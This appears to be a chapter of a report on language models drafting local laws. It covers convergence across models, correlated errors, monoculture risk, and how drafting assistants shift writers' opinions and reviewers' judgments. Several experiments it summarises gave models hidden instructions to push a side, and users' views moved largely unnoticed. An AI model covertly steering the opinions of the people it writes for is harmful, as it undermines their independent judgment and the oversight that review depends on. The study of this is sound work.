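If r is high only among towns that use the same product, competition between suppliers would help a lot. The best-known evidence that competition might not help a lot comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, using more than 70 models, and reported 25 of the models in detail. They scored how alike the answers were with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have related meanings. Answers to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

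When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, built by companies in different countries, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a phone case. Most models wrote that time is a river when asked for a metaphor about time.

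Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the effect. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary, so they will look similar compared with answers to other requests. From the answers of 43 of the original models, they picked pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how they sorted the ideas, 20% or 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

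Nobody knows how it compares with people, because Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot but suspected that models had written most of the submissions. People have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus. Similarly, if most human drafters would give landlords 14 days, a model that always writes 14 adds nothing to r.

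For lawmaking, it matters which features of the texts converge. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures and concluded that they "say similar things in different words". It scaled each measure so that 1 means two models' answers are as close as repeated answers from a single model, and 0 means they are as far apart as random answers to random requests. Overall meaning scored 0.91 and sentence-by-sentence content 0.81, but overlap in exact word sequences scored only 0.34 and the way answers opened 0.12.

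Of the two highest scores, the content score is probably the better guide, since it matched human judgments of meaning more closely (a correlation of 0.61, against 0.42 for overall meaning). But none of these scores is an estimate of r, because two ordinances can be very close in meaning and have different deadlines.

Studies disagree about whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports that models' answers to open-ended prompts have grown more alike since 2023. Qiu and colleagues also found that models converged in overall meaning between 2024 and 2026, but the models moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures where the distance between them changed significantly. Those measures include detailed content, which in a law would include thresholds and exceptions. Over the same period, individual models became more repetitive.

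Different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from guessing. Errors coincided more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

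Random guessing is a weak baseline here too, because question writers make some wrong answers tempting, and people would also tend to choose those. Tempting answers explain the finding about accuracy less easily. A careful town that switches from a cheap model to the best one on the market could end up sharing more mistakes with its neighbours.

### When people write with the same assistant

An official's edits to a model's draft might restore some local variety. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested how much variety survives when people write for themselves and a model only offers to finish their sentences. In the study, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and composed an email asking their boss for leave. Some participants in each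 country got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and the rest got none.

The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. To find which group had moved more, the researchers compared each country's essays written with suggestions to the other country's essays written without them. The Indians moved towards the Americans' natural style more than the Americans moved towards the Indians', though both effects were small (0.22 and 0.12 standard deviations).

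They also trained a program to guess the writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 91% to 84% when the writers had suggestions, and from 83% to 60% on the emails, which didn't mention festivals or dishes that could reveal the country. Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those with suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which could describe a holiday almost anywhere. These details were accurate, so a reviewer checking the essays for errors would have passed them.

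The groups were small. The Indian participants worked on an international platform, so they may have known American habits better than most Indians do. They could also ignore the model's suggestions. They accepted about a quarter of them, which made up roughly half of their text. An official who starts from a complete draft has accepted everything by default and must delete what she doesn't want. But she also has colleagues and lawyers to remind her of local practice.

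### The monoculture argument

The harm from similar drafts may outweigh the benefit of better ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a more accurate shared tool can make everyone worse off, even when nothing unusual goes wrong.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the remaining candidate it ranks highest. A firm can rely on its own human evaluator or on an algorithm that is somewhat more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire takes the candidate the algorithm ranked second, and any mistake in the ranking affects both hires. With separate evaluators, the second firm would rank the candidates independently.

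The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either must be better on average than that ranking's second choice. Second, a firm must do better when a less accurate rival hires before it, because such a rival leaves better candidates behind. Kleinberg and Raghavan then raise the algorithm's accuracy until a firm whose rival uses it is indifferent between the algorithm and its own evaluator. If both firms used their own evaluators instead, each would do better because its rival would be less accurate. With a slightly more accurate algorithm, each firm strictly prefers to use it whatever the other does, but together they still do worse than if neither used it.

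The loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the damage in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk there. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, and about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the share would have been under 1%. But the firms were all filling the same job, and some applicants presumably didn't suit it, so they would have got few interviews from human recruiters either.

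The theorem doesn't apply directly to legislation, because towns don't compete for a repair deadline the way firms compete for a candidate. But they do learn from each other, which creates a similar problem. In an invented example, ten towns regulate holiday lets, and each town's human drafter has a 20% chance of finding an approach that works really well. If the towns draft independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and the others can then copy it. A model with a 30% chance is the better choice for any one council, but if it gives all ten the same approach, the chance that any of them finds a good one is also 30%.

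### Model bills and other deliberate copying

Lawmakers copied each other long before language models. In 2019, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that more than 10,000 bills in American state legislatures were largely copied from interest groups' model bills. Their software scored each bill out of 100, based on the longest passage it shared with a model bill and the number of shared strings of at least five and at least ten words. The count includes only bills that scored 80 or more, and the reporters estimated that legislators had copied another 10,000 less closely.

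Homogenization through AI is the growing similarity of texts written by people who use the same or similar models. Compared with those numbers, it looks like a small addition to an old habit, but it would be much harder to detect. Suppose one town's ordinance reads "A landlord shall restore heating within 14 days of receiving written notice," and another's reads "Once a tenant has complained in writing, the owner has two weeks to get the boiler working." These invented ordinances don't share two consecutive words, so the 2019 software would have found no match. Yet both set the same deadline, and neither protects a tenant who only telephones. A shared default would look like this if a model had added the written-notice requirement in both towns without being asked.

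A model bill also has a sponsor. Critics of the practice told the Center for Public Integrity that the public should know when outsiders have written a bill, and a disclosure rule could plausibly achieve that. Voters would learn much less from a note that the clerk used Gemini, because it would not show which choices were hers and which were the model's.

When governments aim for similar laws, they know what they are matching. In uniform law projects, they agree on a common text or aim beforehand. Australia's domestic violence laws have what Hill calls a mirror structure, in which each state and territory writes its own definition for a shared national problem. EU countries likewise write their own laws to carry out a directive. These texts can differ in wording as much as the two heating ordinances do, but a lawyer in Vienna can compare the Austrian law with the directive and see what her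 parliament added. She can't make that comparison when the similarity comes from a model's shared default, because there is no original text.

This also makes it harder to study convergence since 2023. No published study seems to have tested whether statutes or ordinances have become more alike in that period. The closest work on policy documents, *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), analysed guidance on AI in schools from 35 American states and Puerto Rico. The documents have much in common. All but one cover data privacy, and 86% promote "personalized learning", usually without explaining what it involves. States' priorities were almost unrelated to their demographics, budgets or politics.

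Memon and colleagues traced much of the overlap among the 36 documents to people rather than ChatGPT. Of these documents, 28 cite TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative that publishes a guidance template. Wyoming's guidance uses the template word for word, and Utah and West Virginia adapted it. Federal privacy law explains more of the similarity. Eleven of the documents disclose some use of AI, and some of the common themes may still have come from language models, but the study wasn't designed to identify which ones.

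Researchers now have better material for such a test. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026) introduces a searchable collection of American local codes that lets researchers compare ordinances from different counties. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) proposes searching legislation by meaning as well as by shared text, which might match the two heating ordinances. A match would still not show whether the towns had used the same model, copied a third town or reached the same idea independently.

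### What jurisdictions lose and gain

Besides reducing policy experiments, similar laws share the same weaknesses. If 50 towns require written notice to landlords, and landlords discover that they can avoid their duty by refusing to accept letters, the loophole works in all 50. If the towns' laws varied more, it would fail in many of them, and their councils could show the others how to close it.

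Legal systems with few published texts may lose the most, since models already lacked the local knowledge that some Romanian bills required. A model that falls back on bigger countries' laws could give a Caribbean island a competent ordinance that depends on a housing court, land registry or team of inspectors the island doesn't have.

There is little direct evidence on this. *Place Matters* (2025) compares models' answers to legal questions set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, three places with plenty of published law. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. California puts much of its law into a few large codes, which could explain some of the difference. Across the three cities, models agreed moderately on the most relevant law but agreed on the exact provision only 8% of the time. This is some reason to doubt that r is very high for legal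 details, although models inventing provisions may have caused some of the disagreement.

Consistency also has value. A company that lets flats in 50 towns could follow one set of definitions, and a tenant who moved would keep roughly the same rights. Access to drafting help may be the larger benefit. Turning down the model would not always bring more variety, because a legislator with no staff may instead use a lobbyist's draft that several other states already use.

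Suppose the model's typical error is smaller than a human drafter's, but its errors in different towns are correlated, with an r of 0.5. Any single town gains by using the model. But for the average over 50 towns to be as accurate as with independent human drafters, the model's typical error would have to be about a fifth of the human one (0.14 divided by 0.71). Which comparison matters depends on the law. A tenant with no heating cares about her own town's deadline, not the national average. The average matters more for a rule whose effects add up across the country, such as one that determines how many homes investors can buy.

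### What weakens the effect

Local detail in the request should make drafts less alike, and even rewording helps somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in more demanding ways, for example by telling the model to avoid clichés, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Two models proposed nearly identical budgets for Spain and Germany, which suggests that local facts may influence a draft less than an official expects.

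Giving the model local source texts should help more. If a clerk supplies her town's existing code and asks the model to follow its definitions and penalties, much of the error shared across towns should disappear, though nobody seems to have tested this on ordinances. This won't help where the code doesn't cover the subject, which is often why the town wants a new law. If the model searches the web instead, it may find the same prominent ordinance for every town.

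The evidence is mixed on whether competition between suppliers makes drafts more varied. Hersey (2024) reported that legislators around the world mostly used OpenAI's chatbot, so there may have been little competition at first. In *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026), replies from the same model had an average similarity of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.44 to 0.60 for replies from different models. The constitutions that models wrote for imaginary communities also differed by model. But the models in IssueBench took almost the same stances, and the models in the budget study all cut pensions.

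Suppose the errors in two towns' drafts have a correlation of 0.5 if the towns use the same model and 0.2 if they use different ones, and each town's error has a standard deviation of s. For 50 towns, the standard deviation of the average error would be 0.71s with one supplier and 0.60s if the towns divided equally between two. With ten suppliers it would be 0.49s, still more than three times the figure for independent drafters, because adding suppliers averages out only the errors specific to one product.

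Because models are updated, towns that legislate at different times may not share the same errors. If the 50 towns legislated in five equal batches, each using a new release whose defaults were unrelated to the previous one's, the figure would drop to 0.33s. But the defaults of successive releases from one company are probably related, and the growing repetitiveness that Qiu and colleagues measured would raise r within each batch. An update also changes only future drafts, so a town that enacted the written-notice rule under an old release keeps it until somebody proposes an amendment.

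## How a drafting assistant shifts the views of the person writing

A town that drafts with the same model as its neighbours still has a drafter who knows the town and reads each clause as it is added. She can remove a default that doesn't suit the town, provided she keeps her own view. Several experiments suggest that writing with a language model can move the writer's opinion towards the position its suggestions support, usually without the writer noticing.

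Suppose the seaside clerk has never thought about who should have to prove that a flat is a host's main home. As she types the memo that goes with her ordinance, her assistant suggests a sentence saying that the town should, because few hosts keep records of where they sleep. She accepts half of it and adds an example about her cousin. When the town's lawyer later asks whether she is happy with the clause, she is, and she can explain why. The lawyer takes this as a second opinion, but her view came from the assistant, as the clause did.

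This could affect the second and third links. A writer who has come to agree with a default won't remove it from the draft, and she will sincerely defend it during review.

### An essay about social media

Earlier experiments had found that biased suggestions could change what people wrote in restaurant and film reviews. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether suggestions also change what people think about a public question. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences, in a mock Reddit discussion, on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested a continuation about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing. For half of these people, the model had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good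 for society, and for the other half, that it is bad.

A separate group of 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence. Compared with unaided writers, those with the positive assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Each assistant shifted the essays by about 0.5 standard deviations and the writers' own opinions by about 0.2.

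Convenience explains some but not all of the effect on the essays. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Essays finished in under 160 seconds shifted most, by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, but those that took four to six minutes, ample time for five sentences, still shifted by 0.20. People chose their own pace, so hurrying may not have caused the difference, but the pattern is worrying for offices that draft in a rush.

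Few participants noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Of those whose views it supported, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced, compared with 30% of those whose views it contradicted.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions before the task, since people who have just stated a view may feel bound to stick to it. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but the survey couldn't show how far any individual's opinion had moved.

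### Standardised tests, the death penalty and fracking

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, is the largest study of this effect and closed that gap. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. They preregistered both, putting their plans on record before collecting the data.

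*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. Some wrote alone. Others had an autocomplete tool, running on GPT-3.5, that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey in which the question about testing was hidden among unrelated ones. On a five-point scale, people with the autocomplete tool ended up on average nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote alone. A shift of that size could mean that about half of the writers each moved one step, for example from "not sure" to mild agreement.

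The researchers included the list to test whether people changed their minds just because they had read some good arguments. It moved opinions less than the autocomplete did, and the researchers conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the model's views into their own writing. That is plausible, but the people with the list may also have taken in less, since a list read once at the start is easy to skim, whereas autocomplete offers an argument just when the writer needs the next sentence.

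About 30% of people with the autocomplete tool didn't accept any suggestions, but their opinions shifted too. It seems people can pick up a view from suggestions they don't accept.

In the other experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, which leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. When one participant began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view," the tool suggested saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who wrote with the tool shifted towards the views it suggested, while those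 who wrote alone did not. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier abstract of the study, reports that the opinions in the essays shifted as well.

The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right after, but neither approach reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. About three quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. If the clerk is like these participants, asking her whether the assistant changed her mind would reveal very little.

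Four of the six researchers had also worked on the social media experiment, so this isn't a fully independent replication. But it extends the finding to five more topics and two newer models.

### Why writing would persuade the writer

The simplest explanation for the shift in writers' views is that the assistant gives them new information, and this probably accounts for some of it. But Jakesch and colleagues point out that an assistant that persuaded people with arguments should have more influence as the essay goes on. Their participants' essays favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence, and about equally throughout.

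In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then interviewed each of them over a replay of the session. Several said that a suggestion had appeared before they finished forming a thought of their own. One, a trained writer who found this infuriating, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Instead of working out what they thought about the subject, people were deciding whether they agreed with the sentence on the screen, and they could agree with a great many sentences.

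Agreeing also takes less effort than composing, as several interviewees said, but it saved little time. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7% to 8% sooner. Suggestions were on screen for nearly two of the roughly four minutes the task took. Much of the time people saved on composing apparently went into reading and judging the suggestions.

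People also raised the model's suggested topics in sentences they typed themselves. Someone who had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction, had about four times the odds of mentioning it anywhere in the essay and 1.65 times the odds of mentioning it in her own words. These figures probably overstate the influence, because the model continued whatever the writer had begun, so a person already writing about addiction would get more suggestions about it. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence of influence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections. This may be how people who accepted no suggestions still changed their minds, since a writer can reject every suggested sentence and still write about the subject the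 model raised.

Another explanation is self-persuasion, the tendency of people to be convinced by arguments they have put into words themselves. Williams-Ceci described three versions of it to Dolan. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written because the mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer what they think from what they wrote, as an outsider would. Or the arguments they have just typed may come to mind more easily when they answer the survey. The experiments can't distinguish between these three versions.

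A feeling of control probably makes it easier for the assistant to shift a writer's views. Most of the people whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt entirely in control because they could always delete a suggestion. One participant was sure that the assistant hadn't influenced them, since they had rejected some of its text. Others shortened the suggestions or added stories from their own lives, but usually kept the underlying idea. The clerk's example about her cousin would have a similar effect in her memo. Because the example is her own, the argument around it would start to feel like hers too.

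### Dividing a city budget with a chatbot

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to lawmaking than writing essays about social media. They asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a mayor dividing leftover money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Each participant showed an initial budget to a chatbot for comment, then submitted a final one after at least three exchanges. The chatbot was GPT-3.5 with a hidden instruction that made it liberal, conservative or neutral.

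People moved money towards the chatbot's side, even when that side was opposed to their own. The table gives the average change from the first budget to the last, in percentage points of the total.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

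In both cases, a short conversation led people to move about 8% of the money from two of the areas to the other two. But some of these changes might have happened with any chatbot, and only four of the eight differ significantly from the changes made by the same party's supporters after talking to the neutral chatbot. Across all the combinations of party, chatbot and spending area, 12 of 16 do. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, though its exact size is not.

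These participants had settled on their own budgets before the chatbot commented on them. Mor Naaman, a Cornell researcher who worked on both autocomplete studies, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, so that he knows the seed of the idea is his. An official who did this would have a record of where she started, but the budget experiment suggests that it wouldn't fully protect her from the model's influence, especially if she asked the model for an opinion, as 48% of the participants did.

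Noticing the bias didn't seem to help either. About 54% of the people with a biased chatbot recognised it as biased, and their views shifted about as much as the views of those who didn't. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the people who noticed may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result. People who rated their own knowledge of AI as above average seemed to shift less, though only on some measures.

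Fisher and colleagues also found that all three chatbots argued with much the same techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but framed the budget differently. The conservative chatbot emphasized the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one emphasized a fairer society. A default framing could plausibly influence officials in the same way when they ask a chatbot for comments on a draft.

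The same people also discussed with their chatbot two obscure political topics from a set that included multifamily housing and covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On the topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot moved both parties' supporters in a liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further. The neutral chatbot had declined to take a position on 76% of the statements in a political quiz. Perhaps people like multifamily housing more once they know what it is. Still, a model that had not been told to persuade anyone changed opinions on a policy its users knew little about.

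### Bias that grows with use

Each of these participants spent a few minutes with the assistant, but an official might use one every week for years. The best evidence on repeated use comes from a much simpler task. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In one of them, 50 people first glanced at sets of 12 faces and said whether each set looked more happy or more sad on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people said "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers classified sets as sad 65% of the time.

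New participants then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could then change their own. Before they had seen any of the program's answers, they called 49.9% of the sets sad. By the last block of trials, they had learned the program's bias, and 61% of their first answers, given before they saw the program's answer for that set, were "sad". There was no such drift when participants saw other people's answers instead of the program's. Participants also changed their answer in 33% of the cases where the program disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did.

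The difference arose partly because the program's answers were more biased and partly because of how it was labeled. People's views drifted less when Glickman and Sharot told them that the program was another person. In a separate task with moving dots, people who worked with an accurate program became more accurate, so the same kind of learning could help an official do her job better if the model's defaults were good. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

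The experiment also showed why the program exaggerated the original bias. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3% tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it answered "sad" every time, because nothing else helped predict the answer and always choosing the slightly more common one gave it the best chance of being right. Something similar could happen with a clause on which existing laws disagree for no clear reason. If 53% of ordinances put the burden of proof on the town and 47% on the host, a model might put it on the town nearly every time, and clerks who saw this often enough might come to think of it as normal.

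Judging faces for half a second is very different from drafting. A clerk has time to look things up, and she sees perhaps a few dozen drafts a year, while the participants saw 300 answers in one sitting. The questions about faces also had correct answers, whereas questions about the burden of proof do not.

### Assistants that nobody biased on purpose

In the co-writing experiments, researchers instructed the models to take a side. Naaman calls deliberate bias "a very plausible scenario", according to Scientific American, but most officials presumably use ordinary products, whose natural lean is milder and less consistent. Jakesch and colleagues found that a single hidden instruction wasn't enough, because the model started to agree with writers who argued strongly for the other side. The researchers had to repeat the instruction throughout the text. An ordinary assistant would often follow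 a writer's firm opinions and have more influence on points where she has no opinion.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested ordinary versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. One of the models then wrote its own version from the person's paragraph, their bullet points or just their rating of agreement. The researchers asked people to edit this version until it reflected their opinion. People changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. Just over half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better.

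Other people, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated the writers of the AI versions as more confident and somewhat more extreme. The writers had said they wouldn't want to seem more extreme, but a new group who were warned that this tends to happen didn't edit more. The models exaggerated whatever position the person held, so they didn't steer writers as a whole in one direction. The researchers also didn't measure whether the writers' own opinions changed afterwards. The study does show that people readily approve a model's account of their views. The clerk could sincerely agree with her memo even if it states her position more strongly than she ever held it.

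### Whether officials would change their minds too

No published experiment seems to have tested co-writing on civil servants, government lawyers or legislative staff. Participants in the existing experiments were members of the public, paid a few dollars for a few minutes' work with nothing at stake. Officials know their subject, answer for what they write and often have instructions from someone else. Those instructions may protect them somewhat, since officials can defend a text they were told to write without believing it, and people tend to persuade themselves most when they feel free to choose what they say.

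But expertise and instructions mostly concern the aim of a law. The mayor may have told the clerk to protect housing, and the clerk may feel strongly about it, while neither has an opinion on the burden of proof or the review date. On these details, the clerk is like the people Fisher and colleagues asked about unfamiliar topics. Their results were the same among participants with no prior knowledge, so the chatbots could form opinions as well as change them.

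The effect may also depend on how officials use models. In all the autocomplete experiments, people wrote sentence by sentence. An official who asks for a whole ordinance writes almost none of it, so she persuades herself less, and the weaker effect of the list of arguments suggests that merely reading a model's case also persuades people less. She tends to make the case in her own words later, when she explains the ordinance in a memo or answers questions at a hearing. Nobody has measured whether arguing for a text that already exists convinces her.

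Fisher and colleagues report that some earlier studies of autocomplete found an influence and others didn't. In their own experiment, the conservative chatbot didn't significantly increase Republicans' support for conservative topics, probably because the Republicans already agreed with it.

To see roughly how much a one-off effect would matter to a reviewer, suppose the town's lawyer thinks a clause is as likely to be bad as good, and the clerk, left to herself, would approve 80% of good clauses and 40% of bad ones. Her approval should then raise the lawyer's confidence in the clause from 50% to 67%. In the social media experiment, the positive assistant reduced the share of people who did not call social media good from 65% to 55%, winning over about 15% of them. If a drafting assistant won the clerk over on the same share of the clauses she would otherwise reject, she would approve 83%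 of good clauses and 49% of bad ones, and her approval would justify slightly less confidence, 63%. If years of use raised that share to half, the figure would fall to 56%, making her approval very weak evidence that the clause is good. The lawyer, unable to see the assistant's influence, would still be 67% confident in both cases.

The shifts may not last. The co-writing and budget experiments measured opinions only shortly after the task. Dolan notes that it is unclear whether the effect of autocomplete persists for weeks or months, or whether repeated use would strengthen it. If the effect fades, the clerk could still revive it by rereading her memo before a hearing. The shift also needs to last only until the council votes, because the clause she defended would still be in force even if she again had no opinion on the burden of proof by the spring.

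## Whether overworked reviewers catch what a draft has settled

The clerk's ordinance goes next to the town's lawyer and then to the council, with a memo that she now believes. This review is the third link, and officials who defend AI drafting mostly rely on it to stop a bad default. Psychologists have studied two reasons why it might not.

Anchoring is the pull of a first figure or draft on later judgments, even among people who try to correct for it. The lawyer might think the visitor draft's $250 penalty is too low and raise it to $400, but if she had started from the housing draft's $1,000, she might have cut it to $800. In both cases she checks the penalty and changes it, and she would feel the same pull if a colleague had written the draft. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what it leaves out. A lawyer with automation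 bias never considers the penalty, because the software's earlier drafts were good.

Automation bias leads to errors of acceptance and errors of omission. A lawyer reviewing a draft makes an error of acceptance if she leaves in a citation to a repealed statute. She makes an error of omission if state law requires the town to notify every host before the vote and she forgets this because the draft doesn't mention it.

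Time pressure probably makes all of these failures more likely. The lawyer has to think of reasons for another figure in order to move away from an anchor, and in a hurry she may stop at the first figure that seems tolerable. She has to look things up to avoid an error of acceptance, but this is easy to skip because the approved text looks the same either way. Omissions take the most time to find because they leave nothing in the text to look up, so a tired reviewer will presumably give up on them first.

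### Sentences and loaded dice

The best-known test of anchoring on lawyers is *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack. They gave German legal professionals realistic case files and asked them to choose a sentence. In one experiment, the participants imagined a journalist phoning to ask whether the sentence would be above or below a certain figure. They chose an average of about 33 months when the figure was three years, and about 25 months when it was one year.

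In another experiment, on a shoplifting case, the participants set the prosecutor's demand themselves by throwing a pair of dice that the researchers had loaded to come up 3 or 9. People who threw a 9 chose sentences of about 7.8 months, and people who threw a 3 chose about 5.3, although they all knew that the number came from dice. Experience did not reduce the effect. A further experiment suggested that the effect occurs because arguments against the defendant come to mind more easily after a high figure.

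Dividing the gap between the sentences by the gap between the anchors gives the share of a meaningless difference that ends up in the judgment. This is (7.8 − 5.3)/(9 − 3), or about 0.42, for the dice and about 0.33 for the journalist. If reviewers treated a repair deadline the same way, those who started from a 30-day draft would set it five to seven days longer than those who started from a 14-day draft.

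The comparison is crude, since each experiment had only a few dozen participants and the cases were fictional. But anchoring is among the more reliable effects in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated older experiments with more than 6,000 people and found a clear effect for all four of its anchoring questions. Many nudges have not replicated as well. The sentencing task may even understate the problem for drafts, because a judge has to choose a figure herself, while a reviewer can leave the draft's figure in place and will often prefer to if amending it is difficult.

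The evidence that hurry strengthens anchoring is less direct. Epley and Gilovich (2006) found in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* that people who were drunk or busy memorising letters adjusted less from a starting figure. However, these people had thought of the figure themselves, as someone might guess when Washington was elected by working forward from 1776. Results are less consistent when people are given the figure, as reviewers of a draft are.

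### When the advice comes from a machine

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the older research on automation bias, much of it from aviation, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that novices, experts and teams are all susceptible to it, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured the two kinds of error separately. Students monitored a simulated flight using gauges that were always right. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

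In this research, workload strongly affects how well people catch an automated system's failures. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, people watched an automated system while doing other tasks by hand. They caught about a third of its failures if it had been consistently reliable, and about four fifths if its reliability had varied. People who had nothing else to do caught nearly all of them. So a good record can make checking worse. An official whose last twenty drafts needed no changes has some reason to trust the next one, but is also less likely to notice if it needs changes.

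A flight simulator has gauges, but reviewers have nothing so convenient to compare a draft law with. The participants were also often students. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes three experiments in the Netherlands that were closer to government work. Participants had to decide about a teacher's contract using a prediction of the teacher's performance, which other information contradicted. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

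None of the three experiments, the last of which involved 1,345 civil servants, showed automation bias. People followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. This is evidence against assuming that officials defer to machines because they are machines. It doesn't show that officials check advice well, since they could be equally careless with both sources.

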